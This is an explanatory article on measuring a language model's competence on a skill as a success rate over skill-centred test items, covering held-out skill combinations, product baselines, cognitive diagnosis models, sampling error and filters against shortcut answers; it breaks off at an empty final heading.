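# Competence as success rate on skill-centred datasets: measuring what a language model has learned about a skill

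## Skills, test items and how language models are trained on them

Competence on a skill measures what a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned about that skill. It is the model's success rate on a set of test questions that all require the skill, usually together with other skills. A model trained to sort digits will usually get its own training examples right, but it may have only fitted those examples without learning to sort. Checking whether it has learned to sort requires test questions that differ from the training examples in the right way, and deciding how they should differ is a good deal of the work.

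Arora and Goyal (2023) introduced the measure in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* to study how abilities grow as models get larger. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) used it in *Skill Neologisms* to test whether a newly learned skill works alongside skills that were absent from its training. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), by researchers at INSAIT in Sofia and nine other institutions, uses success rates on single and combined skills to study skills learned separately.

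### Skills, facts and composition

In this literature, a skill is a reusable procedure. Berthon and colleagues give arithmetic operations and logical reasoning as examples and contrast them with factual knowledge. Working out whom a pronoun refers to is a skill because the same procedure applies to inputs that nobody has listed in advance, whereas knowing the year of a battle answers only one or a few questions.

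A language model could sort 472 into 247 by applying a sorting procedure or by recalling a stored answer. There are only 1,000 three-digit strings, so a lookup table with 1,000 entries could sort them all without a sorting procedure. There are 100 million eight-digit strings, so a lookup table is not a plausible explanation for high scores on strings the model has not seen before.

A single correct answer is also limited evidence that a model has learned a skill, because a different procedure can give the same answer. Sorting the digits of 472 gives 247, but so does moving the last digit to the front, which Berthon and colleagues call a right shift. A model that had learned to shift instead of sort would pass this item (an item is one test question with a way of scoring the answer). It would fail on 4165, where sorting gives 1456 and shifting gives 5416. This is one reason to measure a skill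 by the success rate over many items.

Composition is the use of several skills together. For operations on digits, this means applying them in sequence, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. For example, sorting the digits of 472 gives 247, and adding 1 to each digit then gives 358. If $A$ stands for sorting and $B$ for adding, the correct answer for an input $x$ is $B(A(x))$, and longer chains work the same way. The order makes no difference here, because adding first gives 583, which also sorts to 358. It does matter for some pairs, such as sorting and reversing. Sorting 472 and then reversing the result gives 742, while reversing first and then sorting gives 247.

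In ordinary text, skills are combined more loosely. A reader may have to resolve a pronoun and follow a piece of logic in the same sentence, in no fixed order, and Arora and Goyal treat a piece of text as requiring some group of skills. In both cases, a reusable procedure should still work when combined with others. A person who can sort digits and add 1 to each of them can do both in a row without further teaching. Whether a language model can do the same is an empirical question, and the answer helps distinguish learning a skill from fitting examples in practice.

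### Language models and prediction loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities using a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training runs the model over a body of text and adjusts the weights in small steps so that the tokens that actually come next receive higher probability.

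The quantity that training pushes down is the prediction loss, more formally the cross-entropy loss. For a text $w_1 w_2 \dots w_t$ Arora and Goyal write it as

$$\ell = -\sum_i \log \Pr[w_{i+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_i].$$

The lower the probability the model gave to a word, the more that word adds to the loss. A word given probability 1 adds nothing, one given probability 1/2 adds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and one given probability 1/100 adds about 4.6.

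The loss is different from a success rate. Suppose a model must continue "472 sorted is" and gives probability 0.9 to the right digit at each of the three places. Its loss on the answer is about 0.32. If the model always outputs its most probable digit, it answers 247, which counts as fully correct. With probabilities of 0.6, its loss would be higher, but the answer would still count as fully correct.

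No model can eliminate the loss entirely, because human writers could have continued most sentences in several ways. Arora and Goyal split the expected loss into the entropy of the text, which measures this inherent uncertainty, and an excess due to the model's shortcomings. They illustrate the excess with a well-known sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A human reader is certain who feared violence, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that gives equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of $\log 2$ on the question, all of it excess. A missing skill therefore adds to the loss, but its effect is mixed in with the effects of everything else the model predicts well or badly. Arora and Goyal note that two models with the same loss can differ somewhat in how they do on language tasks.

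This limits what the loss can show, even though developers rely on it heavily. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that AI companies should adopt perplexity, which is the same loss on another scale, as a shared measure of progress, and released OpenAI's own record of it. The record covers 13 models, all scored on the same text from OpenAI's codebase, which was kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated from this record that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. That is a large change in how well these models predict code, but it doesn't show whether any one of them can sort digits, which has to be tested by asking the model to sort some.

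### Changing the weights or adding input vectors

Developers usually pretrain a model on a very large corpus and then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose. To teach sorting, for example, the dataset could pair digit strings with their sorted versions. In full fine-tuning every weight can change, so each purpose requires a complete new set of weights. For GPT-3 this meant storing another 175 billion numbers each time, as Hu, Shen and colleagues pointed out in *LoRA* (2021).

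Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, learns a small correction to the weights. Much of a language model consists of large matrices that multiply the signal passing through it. LoRA keeps such a matrix $W_0$ fixed and has the model compute with

$$W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. If $W_0$ has 12,288 rows and columns, the figure for GPT-3, it holds about 151 million numbers. With $B$ four columns wide and $A$ four rows high, the two together hold 98,304. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so that at first the model behaves exactly as before, and then adjusts only $A$ and $B$. The original matrix stays intact in storage, but the model runs with altered weights, and in that sense LoRA is still a form of fine-tuning. It has become the leading economical method. In the experiments behind Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025, it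 matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and fell behind when the data exceeded what the added matrices could hold.

A model uses the same weights for all its abilities, so changing them to teach it a new skill can damage old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Berthon and van der Schaar observed this in *Reasoning with Neologisms* when they fine-tuned models on new string-manipulation skills without special precautions.

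Another family of methods leaves the weights frozen and changes the input. A model looks up each word in a table that assigns it a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and computes from those vectors. Prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant proposed in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), puts a few additional vectors, which correspond to no existing word, in front of the input. Training adjusts only these vectors until the frozen model produces the desired answers. For a model with 11 billion parameters, a prefix of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers per task. With a longer prefix, prompt tuning at that size matched full fine-tuning on a set of eight English comprehension tasks, but on smaller models it did worse than fine-tuning.

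Skill tokens are learned vectors of the same sort. Berthon and colleagues, who call them "skill neologisms", add a short block of vectors to the model's vocabulary for each skill and insert it where the skill's name would appear. In a prompt that asks for 472 to be sorted and then increased by 1, the block replaces the word for sorting and the rest of the prompt stays the same. A skill token stands for one step of a task, while a prompt-tuning prefix typically stands for the whole task, so a user can in principle combine two separately learned blocks in one prompt. The blocks in the main digit experiments had 20 vectors, or 17,920 numbers, while the LoRA version of the same training adjusted about 2.9 million.

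The word "neologism" comes from a 2025 position paper, *We Can’t Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, which proposed coining new words for concepts that people and machines do not yet share. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2026) trained single new words to control features of a model's answers such as flattery and length. Berthon and colleagues applied the idea to procedures instead of answering styles.

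Berthon and colleagues also looked for signs that ordinary words already work like this. They gave four openly available models three worked examples of a logical operation and asked them to apply it to short strings of bits. For the operation XOR (output 1 if two bits differ), adding the name to the prompt raised accuracy more than adding a plain English description. For its opposite, XNOR, neither helped. The name XOR appears about 15 times as often as XNOR in recent text, and the researchers infer that frequent use had encoded the procedure in the word. This seems plausible, but the description of XNOR did not help either, so the models may have been worse at that operation regardless of its name.

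Freezing the weights preserves the model's existing skills as long as the new vectors are left out of the prompt. It also limits what the vectors can teach, because they can only use mechanisms already present in the weights. Berthon and colleagues, citing earlier theoretical work, say that the new task must not differ too much from what the model was trained on in pretraining. The method also takes more computation than the number of trained parameters suggests, because each training step still has to pass through the entire model.

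### Skill-centred data and held-out skills

Both approaches need training examples, and the choice of examples affects what the model learns. Most datasets are task-centred. A collection of school mathematics problems, for example, groups items of one general kind without listing the skills each item requires. One problem may require reading a table and sorting its entries, while another may require only addition. A model that scores 80% on the collection may have failed every item that involves sorting, or none of them.

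A skill-centred dataset contains only items that require one chosen skill, the target skill. If the target skill is sorting, the items could include sorting the digits of 472 (247), sorting them and then adding 1 to each digit (358), and sorting them and then reversing their order (742). The partner skills, here adding and reversing, vary from item to item. An item that requires only adding 1 to each digit is excluded. Berthon and colleagues train skill tokens on this kind of data, reasoning that the target skill is then the only thing all the examples have in common. They also test the model on such data and take its success rate as its competence on the skill.

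Test items must differ from training items, or a lookup table would pass. Researchers usually set some data aside before training begins. Arora and Goyal observe that the pretraining corpus is often so large that the model trains on each passage only once or a few times, and its loss on text set aside from the same corpus ends up almost equal to its loss on the training text. This is good evidence against rote memory of passages but much weaker evidence about how the model handles new situations, because the text set aside resembles the training text in every general respect.

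Researchers distinguish in-distribution test data, which come from the same process as the training data, from out-of-distribution data, which differ from the training data in some systematic way. For a model trained to sort the digits of many three-digit strings, 365 is in-distribution even if that string was not in the training data. Strings longer than any in training would be out-of-distribution, and so would a combination of operations that never occurred in training.

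Of the ways a test item can differ from the training data, a new combination of skills bears most directly on whether a skill is reusable. Suppose a model can already add 1, subtract 1 and reverse, and a researcher now teaches it to sort. The training data contain sorting alone, sorting with adding and sorting with subtracting, but leave out reversing, which is the held-out skill. Sorting with adding on fresh digits is then in-distribution, while sorting with reversing is out-of-distribution. If the model has learned sorting as a procedure, it should do about as well on both. If it has only fitted the combinations in its training data, it can succeed at sorting with adding and fail at sorting with reversing.

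"Held out" here means held out only from the training on the new skill. The model must already be able to reverse digits, since otherwise a wrong answer to the item whose solution is 742 could come from a mistake in reversing and would reveal little about sorting. The researcher also has to know that the combination was absent from training, which is difficult with a model pretrained on much of the web. Berthon and van der Schaar therefore used artificial string manipulations, so that they could control which skills the base model had and the model could not have seen the answers in pretraining.

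## What competence on a skill means

Scholars have named thousands of language skills, and a trained model has probably learned others that have no name. Arora and Goyal wanted a measure of skill that would work without a complete list. They assume only that some set of skills exists and that understanding any text requires several of them, and they base their definition of competence on these assumptions.

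### Arora and Goyal's definition

The definition starts from a graph with skills on one side and text-pieces on the other. A text-piece is between a paragraph and a few pages long, and a line connects it to each skill needed to understand it. A model counts as understanding a text-piece if it can answer multiple-choice questions about it, such as "Who feared violence?" after the sentence about the councilmen and the demonstrators. The training text does not contain these questions. An unspecified process adds them at test time and may tailor them to the model.

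Arora and Goyal treat the lines in the graph as random. The councilmen sentence requires pronoun resolution, but also an understanding of "because" and some knowledge of permits and demonstrations. Another sentence with an ambiguous pronoun would need quite different background knowledge. They therefore model every text-piece as requiring exactly $k$ skills, drawn independently from one probability distribution over all skills. An unspecified process then turns those $k$ skills into text. The same skill could be drawn twice for one text-piece, but this hardly ever happens when the set of skills is very large.

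Competence on a skill $s$, which is Definition 7 in their paper, then takes four steps:

1. Fix $s$ and draw $k-1$ partner skills at random from the distribution.
2. Produce a text-piece that requires all $k$ skills, and add the multiple-choice questions.
3. Take the model's expected prediction loss on the answers, over all text-pieces of this kind, as its error rate.
4. Subtract the error rate from 1.

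The third step is slightly inconsistent, because Arora and Goyal say that the error rate lies between 0 and 1, but a cross-entropy loss can exceed 1. The loss of 4.6 at a probability of 1/100, for example, would make competence negative. Elsewhere they describe competence more simply, as the fraction of text-pieces requiring the skill whose questions the model answers correctly. In their analysis they also count a text-piece as a mistake if the total loss on its questions is at least 1/2, which turns the loss into a pass or a fail. Competence is then an ordinary success rate, and later researchers have used it in that sense.

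The definition extends to groups of skills with almost no change. For a pair, the tester fixes both skills and draws $k-2$ other skills instead of $k-1$. If $k=5$, so that every text-piece requires five skills, each text-piece is a test item for five single skills, ten pairs, ten triples, five groups of four and one group of five. Arora and Goyal's main theorem, on how competence on groups of skills grows with model size, depends on this overlap.

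A model can also have several competences on one skill. Arora and Goyal divide text into clusters, such as newspapers, mathematics and computer code, that share skills but not text-pieces, and they define competence separately for each cluster. A model could be good at logical reasoning in newspaper articles and poor at it in mathematics. A single number for logical reasoning in general would require deciding how much weight to give each cluster.

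### The 2026 version

Berthon and colleagues replaced the unspecified text-making process with a skill-centred dataset, which researchers can actually build. Each item requires the target skill $S$ and $k-1$ partners from a list $\Sigma$ of skills that the model has already mastered, and $k$ varies from item to item between 1 and a maximum $k_{\max}$, in proportions that the researcher chooses. Competence is the success rate on this dataset:

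$$\tau_S = \Pr[\text{the model answers a random item from } \mathcal{D}(S,\Sigma) \text{ correctly}].$$

Sorting the digits of 472 is an item with $k=1$, and sorting them and then adding 1 to each is an item with $k=2$. In the digit experiments, the model writes out the whole answer instead of choosing from a list.

Arora and Goyal use $\tau_s$ for the test task and define competence as 1 minus the error rate on that task. Berthon and colleagues use $\tau_S$ for the score itself.

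Letting $k$ start at 1, as the 2026 definition does, is important because it adds items that require only the target skill. These items show how often the model can apply that skill when nothing else can go wrong. In the 2023 definition, every text-piece requires the same number of skills, so if that number is five, the target skill is always tested with four others. Berthon and colleagues also report their digit results separately for items with two skills and items with three, although the definition would allow a single average. The separate results are much easier to interpret, because the average depends heavily on the proportion of each kind of item.

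### Why the score is a lower bound

When a model gets an item wrong, the tester often cannot tell which skill failed. Digit strings are a partial exception. If the task is to sort 472, add 1 to each digit and reverse the result, the right answer is 853, and a model that answers 358 has evidently skipped the reversal. A wrong answer about the councilmen is harder to diagnose, since the model may have misread the pronoun or may not know that demonstrations can turn violent.

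Arora and Goyal count a failed item as a failure for every skill it requires, and for every group of those skills, without trying to find out which skill caused the failure. They call this conservative, because a model could be perfect on four skills and still fail an item through a weak grasp of the fifth. The method requires no theory of what skills are or of how a mind or a model combines them, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of either.

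They conclude that the measured competence is a lower bound on the true one. Suppose that a model can answer an item correctly only by applying the target skill correctly. Every correct answer is then a success for the target skill, but a wrong answer may come from a failure in a partner skill. The success rate on the items therefore cannot be higher than the rate at which the model applies the target skill correctly in them, and it will usually be lower.

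How much lower depends on the partners. Take text-pieces that require five skills, and a model that applies each of the five correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets everything right in

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

of the text-pieces. Since every failure counts against all five skills, its measured competence on each of them is 0.77. If the errors were not independent, the figure could lie anywhere between 0.75, when no two errors ever fall on the same text-piece, and 0.95, when all five skills always fail together. Independence is thus close to the worst case in this example. The lower bound itself holds for any pattern of errors.

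### The product baseline

Researchers can multiply success rates to get a baseline, then compare it with how a model actually performs on combined items. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) explains that, for two-part problems, this baseline assumes the model solves each part as often inside the combined problem as it does alone, and that its success on one part is independent of its success on the other.

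The baseline also applies only to single attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two parts half the time and gets two attempts. It has a 75% chance of solving a given part at least once, and multiplying the chances for the two parts gives 56%. But to solve the combined problem, it must get both parts right in the same attempt, and the chance of doing so at least once in two attempts is only 44%. A researcher who multiplied the two-attempt scores would see a shortfall of 12 percentage points, even if the model had no difficulty combining the parts.

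*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) used the baseline on school mathematics. Each item chains two word problems by making the answer to one an unknown quantity, $X$, in the other. A model with accuracies $S_1$ and $S_2$ on the separate problems should get a fraction $S_1 \times S_2$ of the chained items right. The paper's "reasoning gap" compares the model's actual accuracy on chained items with this product. In the four model families the paper compared, the cheaper models did about as well as the expensive ones on separate problems but considerably worse on chained ones.

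*When Skills Fail to Compose* applies the same idea to separately learned digit skills. Two skills "interfere" if the model's accuracy with both in one prompt is significantly below the product of its single-skill accuracies in at least two of three training runs. The product is the right comparison because a model that applies each skill imperfectly will fail some combined items even if the skills do not interfere. The significance test treats the single-skill and combined results as independent although they use the same inputs, so the p-values are approximate.

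Success on combined operations can also exceed the product of the success rates on the individual operations. Before learning any new skill, Berthon and colleagues' base model got 84% of single-operation items right on strings of nine digits, a length it had not trained on. If errors were independent, it would get 59% right with three operations in a row. It scored 74% on three-operation combinations that had occurred in its training and 58% on combinations that had not. One likely reason for the higher score is that the model had trained on those combinations. Another is that some operations hide the errors of others. If a model reverses a string incorrectly but keeps all its digits, sorting the string afterwards still gives the right answer.

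### How the mixture changes the score

With $k$ varying from item to item, the arithmetic needs one more ingredient. Let $a$ be the rate at which the model applies the target skill correctly, $b$ the rate for each partner, and $p(k)$ the share of items that require $k$ skills. If errors are independent,

$$\tau_S = a \sum_{k=1}^{k_{\max}} p(k)\, b^{\,k-1}.$$

If a third of the items require one skill, a third require two and a third require three, this equals $a(1+b+b^2)/3$. The table gives three cases.

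| Target skill | Each partner | Items with k = 1 | Items with k = 2 | Items with k = 3 | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The model applies the target skill equally well in the top two rows, but its competence drops from 0.81 to 0.66 because the partners are weaker. In the bottom row it is worse at the target skill but still scores 0.79. The score therefore depends on the skill, the set of partners and the distribution over $k$, and "competence of 0.81 on sorting" is hard to interpret without the last two.

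Giving two models the same dataset does not fully solve the problem. The rows of the table could describe three models that took the same test but differ in how well they add and reverse, as well as in how well they sort. Using partner skills that the model has already mastered reduces the problem, but mastery varies with the items. Berthon and colleagues' base model applied single operations almost perfectly to strings of two to four digits, but failed about one time in six at nine digits. Even if a model learned the new skill flawlessly, it could not be expected to score much above 0.84 on nine-digit items that combine that skill with one partner.

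Comparing different skills within one model is safer, at least in Arora and Goyal's setting, where the partners for every skill come from the same distribution. If errors are independent, the measured competence on each skill is the model's own rate for that skill multiplied by $m^{k-1}$, where $m$ is its average rate over all skills. This multiplier is the same for every skill. With $k=5$ and $m=0.95$ it is about 0.81, so a skill that the model applies correctly 95% of the time scores 0.77, and one that it applies correctly 60% of the time scores 0.49. Both scores are too low, but the order of the skills and the ratios between them are right. This no longer holds if a researcher chooses different partners for different skills.

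### Lucky guesses and shortcuts

The lower bound holds only if a model must use the target skill correctly to reach a correct answer. Multiple-choice questions easily violate this condition. Suppose a model can resolve the pronoun in 60% of sentences and picks one of two options at random in the rest. It will answer about 80% of the questions correctly, so its measured competence will be too high.

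Here Arora and Goyal's use of the loss has an advantage over a plain success rate, though it is awkward in the definition. Their analysis counts any loss of at least 1/2 as a mistake. A model that is undecided between two options has a loss of 0.69, so it fails every such question, whereas its success rate would be one half. To pass, a model has to give the right answer a probability above about 0.61. A model that guesses with great confidence can still pass the questions it happens to guess right.

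When a model has to write out a string of digits, blind guessing rarely gives the right answer, but a shortcut can do so more often. Of the 1,000 three-digit strings, 220 are already in ascending order, so a model that merely copies its input scores 22% on sorting them. With eight digits, copying succeeds on only about 0.02% of strings. A tester who used only short strings could mistake the 22% for a weak ability to sort.

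An older study of schoolchildren shows how much a shortcut can distort a test. In *Cognitive Assessment Models With Few Assumptions*, Junker and Sijtsma (2001) reanalysed the answers of 417 pupils to nine reasoning tasks. The pupils learned, for example, that stick A was shorter than stick B and B shorter than C, and then had to say how A compared with C without seeing the two side by side. Some tasks used disks instead of sticks, and the disks differed visibly enough that many children could apparently answer by eye. The testers had recorded the children's explanations, so they could give credit only for answers reached by deduction. No child earned credit on the tasks with four and five disks. If the testers had scored only the answers, they would have credited some children with a deduction they had not made.

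Weakness in the other skills an item requires lowers a model's measured competence, while guesses and shortcuts raise it, and the score alone is not enough to tell which effect is larger. The score can be called a lower bound only after someone has shown that the items require the skill.

### Separating the skills

Educators faced this problem long before language model researchers did. A pupil who fails a question that requires both using fractions and reading a table may lack either skill, and a teacher would like to know which. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, developed cognitive diagnosis models to infer which skills a person has based on their right and wrong answers.

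These models start from a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each item and a column for each skill. An entry is 1 if the item requires the skill and 0 if it doesn't. It contains the same information as Arora and Goyal's graph. The simplest widely used model, known as DINA, assumes that a person either has a skill or lacks it, and adds two numbers for each item $j$: a slip rate $s_j$ and a guess rate $g_j$. Then

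$$P(\text{correct}) = \begin{cases} 1 - s_j & \text{if the person has every skill the item requires,} \\ g_j & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To see how this differs from competence as a success rate, suppose a model can sort and add digits but cannot reverse them. Suppose also that every item has a slip rate of 0.05 and a guess rate of 0.02.

| Item | Sort | Add 1 | Reverse | Chance of success |
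|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Sort, then add 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Sort, then reverse | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |

If the three kinds of item are equally common, the model's competence on sorting is 0.64. A diagnosis based on the same answers would attribute the failures to reversing and classify sorting as mastered, because the model nearly always succeeds when sorting occurs alone or with adding.

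DINA has one slip rate for the whole item, however many skills the item requires. Junker and Sijtsma also describe a related model, NIDA, in which each skill has its own slip and guess rates, and the chance of success on an item is the product of the chances for each skill. If an item requires five skills, a person who has them all and slips on each 5% of the time has a 0.77 chance of success under NIDA, the same as the product baseline. Every additional skill is another opportunity to slip under NIDA, but under DINA a person who has all the skills need not do worse on an item because it requires more of them.

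The terms "slip" and "guess" suggest that the models explain more about the test-taker than they do. Junker and Sijtsma warn that real slips and guesses may be the least important reasons for unexpected answers. The task may be poorly worded, the Q-matrix may be wrong, or the person may have used another method, as the children did with the disks. A high estimated guess rate can therefore be a sign of a shortcut, but we can't identify the shortcut from the rate alone.

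Separating skills also requires the right test items. *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (2017) reviews what DINA needs to determine from the answers how common each combination of skills is among the test-takers. Every skill must have an item that requires only that skill, and must occur in at least three items. Single-skill items are necessary because, if every item requires two or more skills, someone with exactly one skill fails just like someone with none, and no amount of testing can tell them apart. Arora and Goyal's text-pieces fail the single-skill condition whenever $k$ is greater than 1. A dataset of the 2026 kind contains items for the target skill alone, but it would also need single-skill items for each partner skill.

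Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Skills*, had experts write 210 accounting and finance questions, three for each of 70 concepts, and used the questions to diagnose 30 models. They point out that GPT-4o and a specialised financial model had similar overall accuracy on an existing benchmark, but GPT-4o was better at calculation and the specialised model was better at financial concepts. Their 70 concepts mix knowledge with procedure, so many are not skills in Arora and Goyal's sense.

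Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, worked on a larger scale, with the answers of 2,765 models to 903 difficult mathematics problems. They grouped the problems, which had no skill labels, into 28 capabilities by the similarity of their texts and solutions. These groups gave them an initial Q-matrix, which they revised using the models' answers. With 28 capabilities there are about 268 million possible profiles of strengths and weaknesses, too many for the classical methods, so much of their work went into an algorithm that avoids going through them all.

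Such a diagnosis answers a question that a single success rate leaves open, but it requires a Q-matrix, answers from many models and an assumption about how skills combine. DINA also assumes that a model either has a skill or doesn't. Arora and Goyal reject that assumption, since both people and language models resolve pronouns correctly in some texts and not in others. To find out whether one model has learned one new skill, it is usually simpler to pair that skill with others that the model has clearly mastered.

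### Sampling error

A measured competence comes from a limited number of items, and another sample would give a slightly different result. If the true success rate is $p$ and the $N$ items are independent, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

Berthon and colleagues use this formula for their test of the words XOR and XNOR, which had 100 items in each condition. Their test on combining natural-language skills had 50 queries. At a true success rate of 0.8, the standard error is 0.04 with 100 items and 0.057 with 50. The standard error is largest at a true rate of 0.5, where it is 0.05 with 100 items and 0.071 with 50. A rough 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so an observed rate of 0.8 on 50 items is compatible with true rates from about 0.69 to 0.91.

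The difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone, because both have sampling error. The drop from 0.81 to 0.66 in the earlier example would be about 2.4 standard errors with 100 separate items for each score, and about 1.7 with 50. With 50 items per score, a researcher could easily miss a real drop of that size, or see one that wasn't there.

The formula breaks down near 0 and 1, and scores on well-learned skills tend to be close to 1. If a model gets all 50 items right, the estimated standard error is zero, as if its competence were known to be exactly 1. Yet a model with a true success rate of 94% would get all 50 right about one time in twenty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues for similar reasons against using the usual normal-approximation error bars on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. It found that bootstrap intervals, which come from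 resampling the data, also performed poorly, and it recommends Bayesian intervals or better-suited classical ones.

The same paper points out that test questions are often correlated, and those in a skill-centred dataset almost certainly are. Suppose 100 items combine sorting with five partners, 20 items each, and the model succeeds on every item with four of the partners and fails every item with the fifth. Its score is 0.80, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.04. That is a fair estimate of the uncertainty about these five partners. But the test provides only five observations about partners in general, and asking more questions about the same five would not increase that number.

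### Competence in linguistics

In linguistics, "competence" has almost the opposite meaning. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in speech. A tired speaker may say "the chickens crosses the road" despite knowing that the verb should be "cross". Chomsky would call this a mistake of performance. Arora and Goyal's measure is a success rate on questions, so a linguist would call it a measure of performance, from which one might draw conclusions about competence.

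Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, tried to get closer to the linguists' meaning. They define a model as competent at a task to the extent that its answers depend on the properties that determine the right answer, and not on others that merely tend to accompany them. For example, the choice between "is" and "are" should depend on whether the subject is singular or plural, and not on whether a phrase such as "a genus of apes" comes between the subject and the verb.

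To measure this, Davies and colleagues train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from the model's internal vectors. They then alter the vectors until the probe reads a different value, let the model finish its computation and check whether its answer changes. A competent model should change its answer if the altered property matters to the task, and otherwise keep it. The score, again from 0 to 1, is the average agreement between the model's answers and those that the task's true structure implies after each alteration. They tried the method on BERT and RoBERTa, two small and well-studied language models, with 14 tasks about relations between words, such as completing "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light" with "device".

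Two models with the same success rate can get different scores on this measure, for instance if one relies on a coincidence in the test sentences, so the measure is attractive where shortcuts are a worry. But it requires access to the model's internal vectors and a list of the properties that matter. An intervention is also informative only if it changes the intended property and leaves the rest alone, which Davies and colleagues describe as a key technical difficulty. A skill-centred dataset needs none of this, but it tests for shortcuts only indirectly, by varying the partner skills and the inputs.

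### Skills defined by what training improves

*Skill-it!* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines a skill differently, as a unit of behaviour with an associated body of data, such that training a model on part of the data lowers its prediction loss on the rest. Generating questions in Spanish is a skill by this definition, and so is predicting the text of tax court rulings, even though predicting them takes many procedures and much factual knowledge.

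The loss can also improve without the model producing a single correct answer. Suppose a model that is learning to sort raises the probability of the right digit from 0.1 to 0.3 at each of three places, while some wrong digit stays at 0.5. Its loss on the answer falls from 6.9 to 3.6, which Chen and colleagues would count as progress. But if the model always outputs the most probable digit, its success rate remains zero.

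Their definition suits their purpose of choosing training data. They wanted to know which skills help a model learn others. A model trained on a mixture of English and Spanish question tasks reached a 4.1% lower loss on Spanish question generation than one trained on that task alone, despite training on only a quarter as much Spanish question-generation data. They also found that plausible labels often fail to identify useful skills. For example, when they divided a collection of instructions by type, training on nearly any group helped with nearly every other, and sampling the groups evenly was hardly better than sampling the whole collection at random.

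## When a test item requires a skill, and how such datasets are built

A success rate measures competence on a skill only if the items require that skill. In one loose sense, an item requires a skill if its prompt names the skill, for instance by telling a model to shift the digits of a number and then sort them. In another, an item requires a skill if a typical solver would use the skill to answer it. In the strictest sense, an item requires a skill if nobody can get it right without that skill, except by luck. The argument that measured competence is a lower bound depends on the strict sense, but most methods of building a dataset establish only one of the looser ones.

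### Using a skill and needing it

Most people asked to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 would add them one after another, so a teacher could reasonably label the item "repeated addition". But someone who knows the formula would multiply 100 by 101 and halve the result to get 5,050. This person would score highly on a "repeated addition" dataset full of such sums, even if they were bad at repeated addition.

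Some items in the digit task name a skill that does not affect the answer. Shifting 472, which moves the last digit to the front, and then sorting gives 247, the same as sorting alone. This holds for every string, because a shift changes only the order of the digits and sorting discards that order. A model that ignores the shift and only sorts will therefore get all these items right. The shift does matter when it comes after the sort. Sorting 472 and then shifting gives 724, but a model that only sorts would answer 247.

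Berthon and colleagues test each pair of skills in both orders equally often, so a model that could sort but never shifted would get about half of the sorting-and-shifting items right. When they trained the skill token for shifting without ascending sorting, accuracy on the two skills together was 0.52, and without descending sorting it was 0.46. These averages don't show which order the successes came from, but a model that had learned nothing about shifting from the token could have scored about the same. The model had learned something from it, because accuracy was 0.92 when the held-out partner was adding 1, and those items do require the shift.

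Partner skills can be idle too. In the digit task, one partner skill is the identity operation, which copies its input, so an item that combines it with shifting counts as a two-skill item but requires only shifting. Another is polarity, which turns odd digits into 1 and even digits into 0. Combining it in either order with the new skill of inverted polarity, which does the opposite, gives the same answer as inverted polarity alone. These items still test the target skill, but they are easier than their value of $k$ suggests.

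### Keeping only inputs with distinct answers

*When Skills Fail to Compose* removed such cases in two stages. Its six new digit skills make 30 ordered pairs, and the first stage dropped three that could never be informative. Shifting left and shifting right cancel out in either order, so a model could answer by copying the input. Inverted polarity leaves only zeros and ones, so then taking each digit's remainder after division by 3 changes nothing.

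For their main comparison, they then kept an input only if four strings all differed: the input, the result of the first step alone, the result of the second step alone, and the result of both steps in order. This way, a model could not get credit for copying the input or skipping a step.

Shifting and then sorting would never pass this filter, since the full answer is always the same as the answer from sorting alone. Sorting and then shifting passes for some inputs:

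| Input | Sort only | Shift only | Sort, then shift | All four differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 472 | 247 | 247 | 724 | No |
| 427 | 247 | 742 | 724 | Yes |
| 4165 | 1456 | 5416 | 6145 | Yes |

The filter rejects 472 even though neither step alone gives 724. This is stricter than a plain success rate requires, but it helps when studying errors, because a model that answered 247 could have left out either step.

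The filter accepts 427, but reversing 427 also gives 724, so a model could get the item right by reversing the string instead of sorting and shifting it. The filter excludes only the shortcuts its designers thought of. With 4165, neither reversing nor sorting in descending order gives the right answer, and such coincidences generally become rarer as strings get longer. The study used eight-digit strings, where the filter lowered average accuracy on combined skills by only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

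In practice, a tester can show that an item requires a skill only relative to a list of other procedures that a model might use. This list is short for digit strings, and a program can check it, but nobody knows what belongs on the list for a question about a newspaper article.

### Construction by rule

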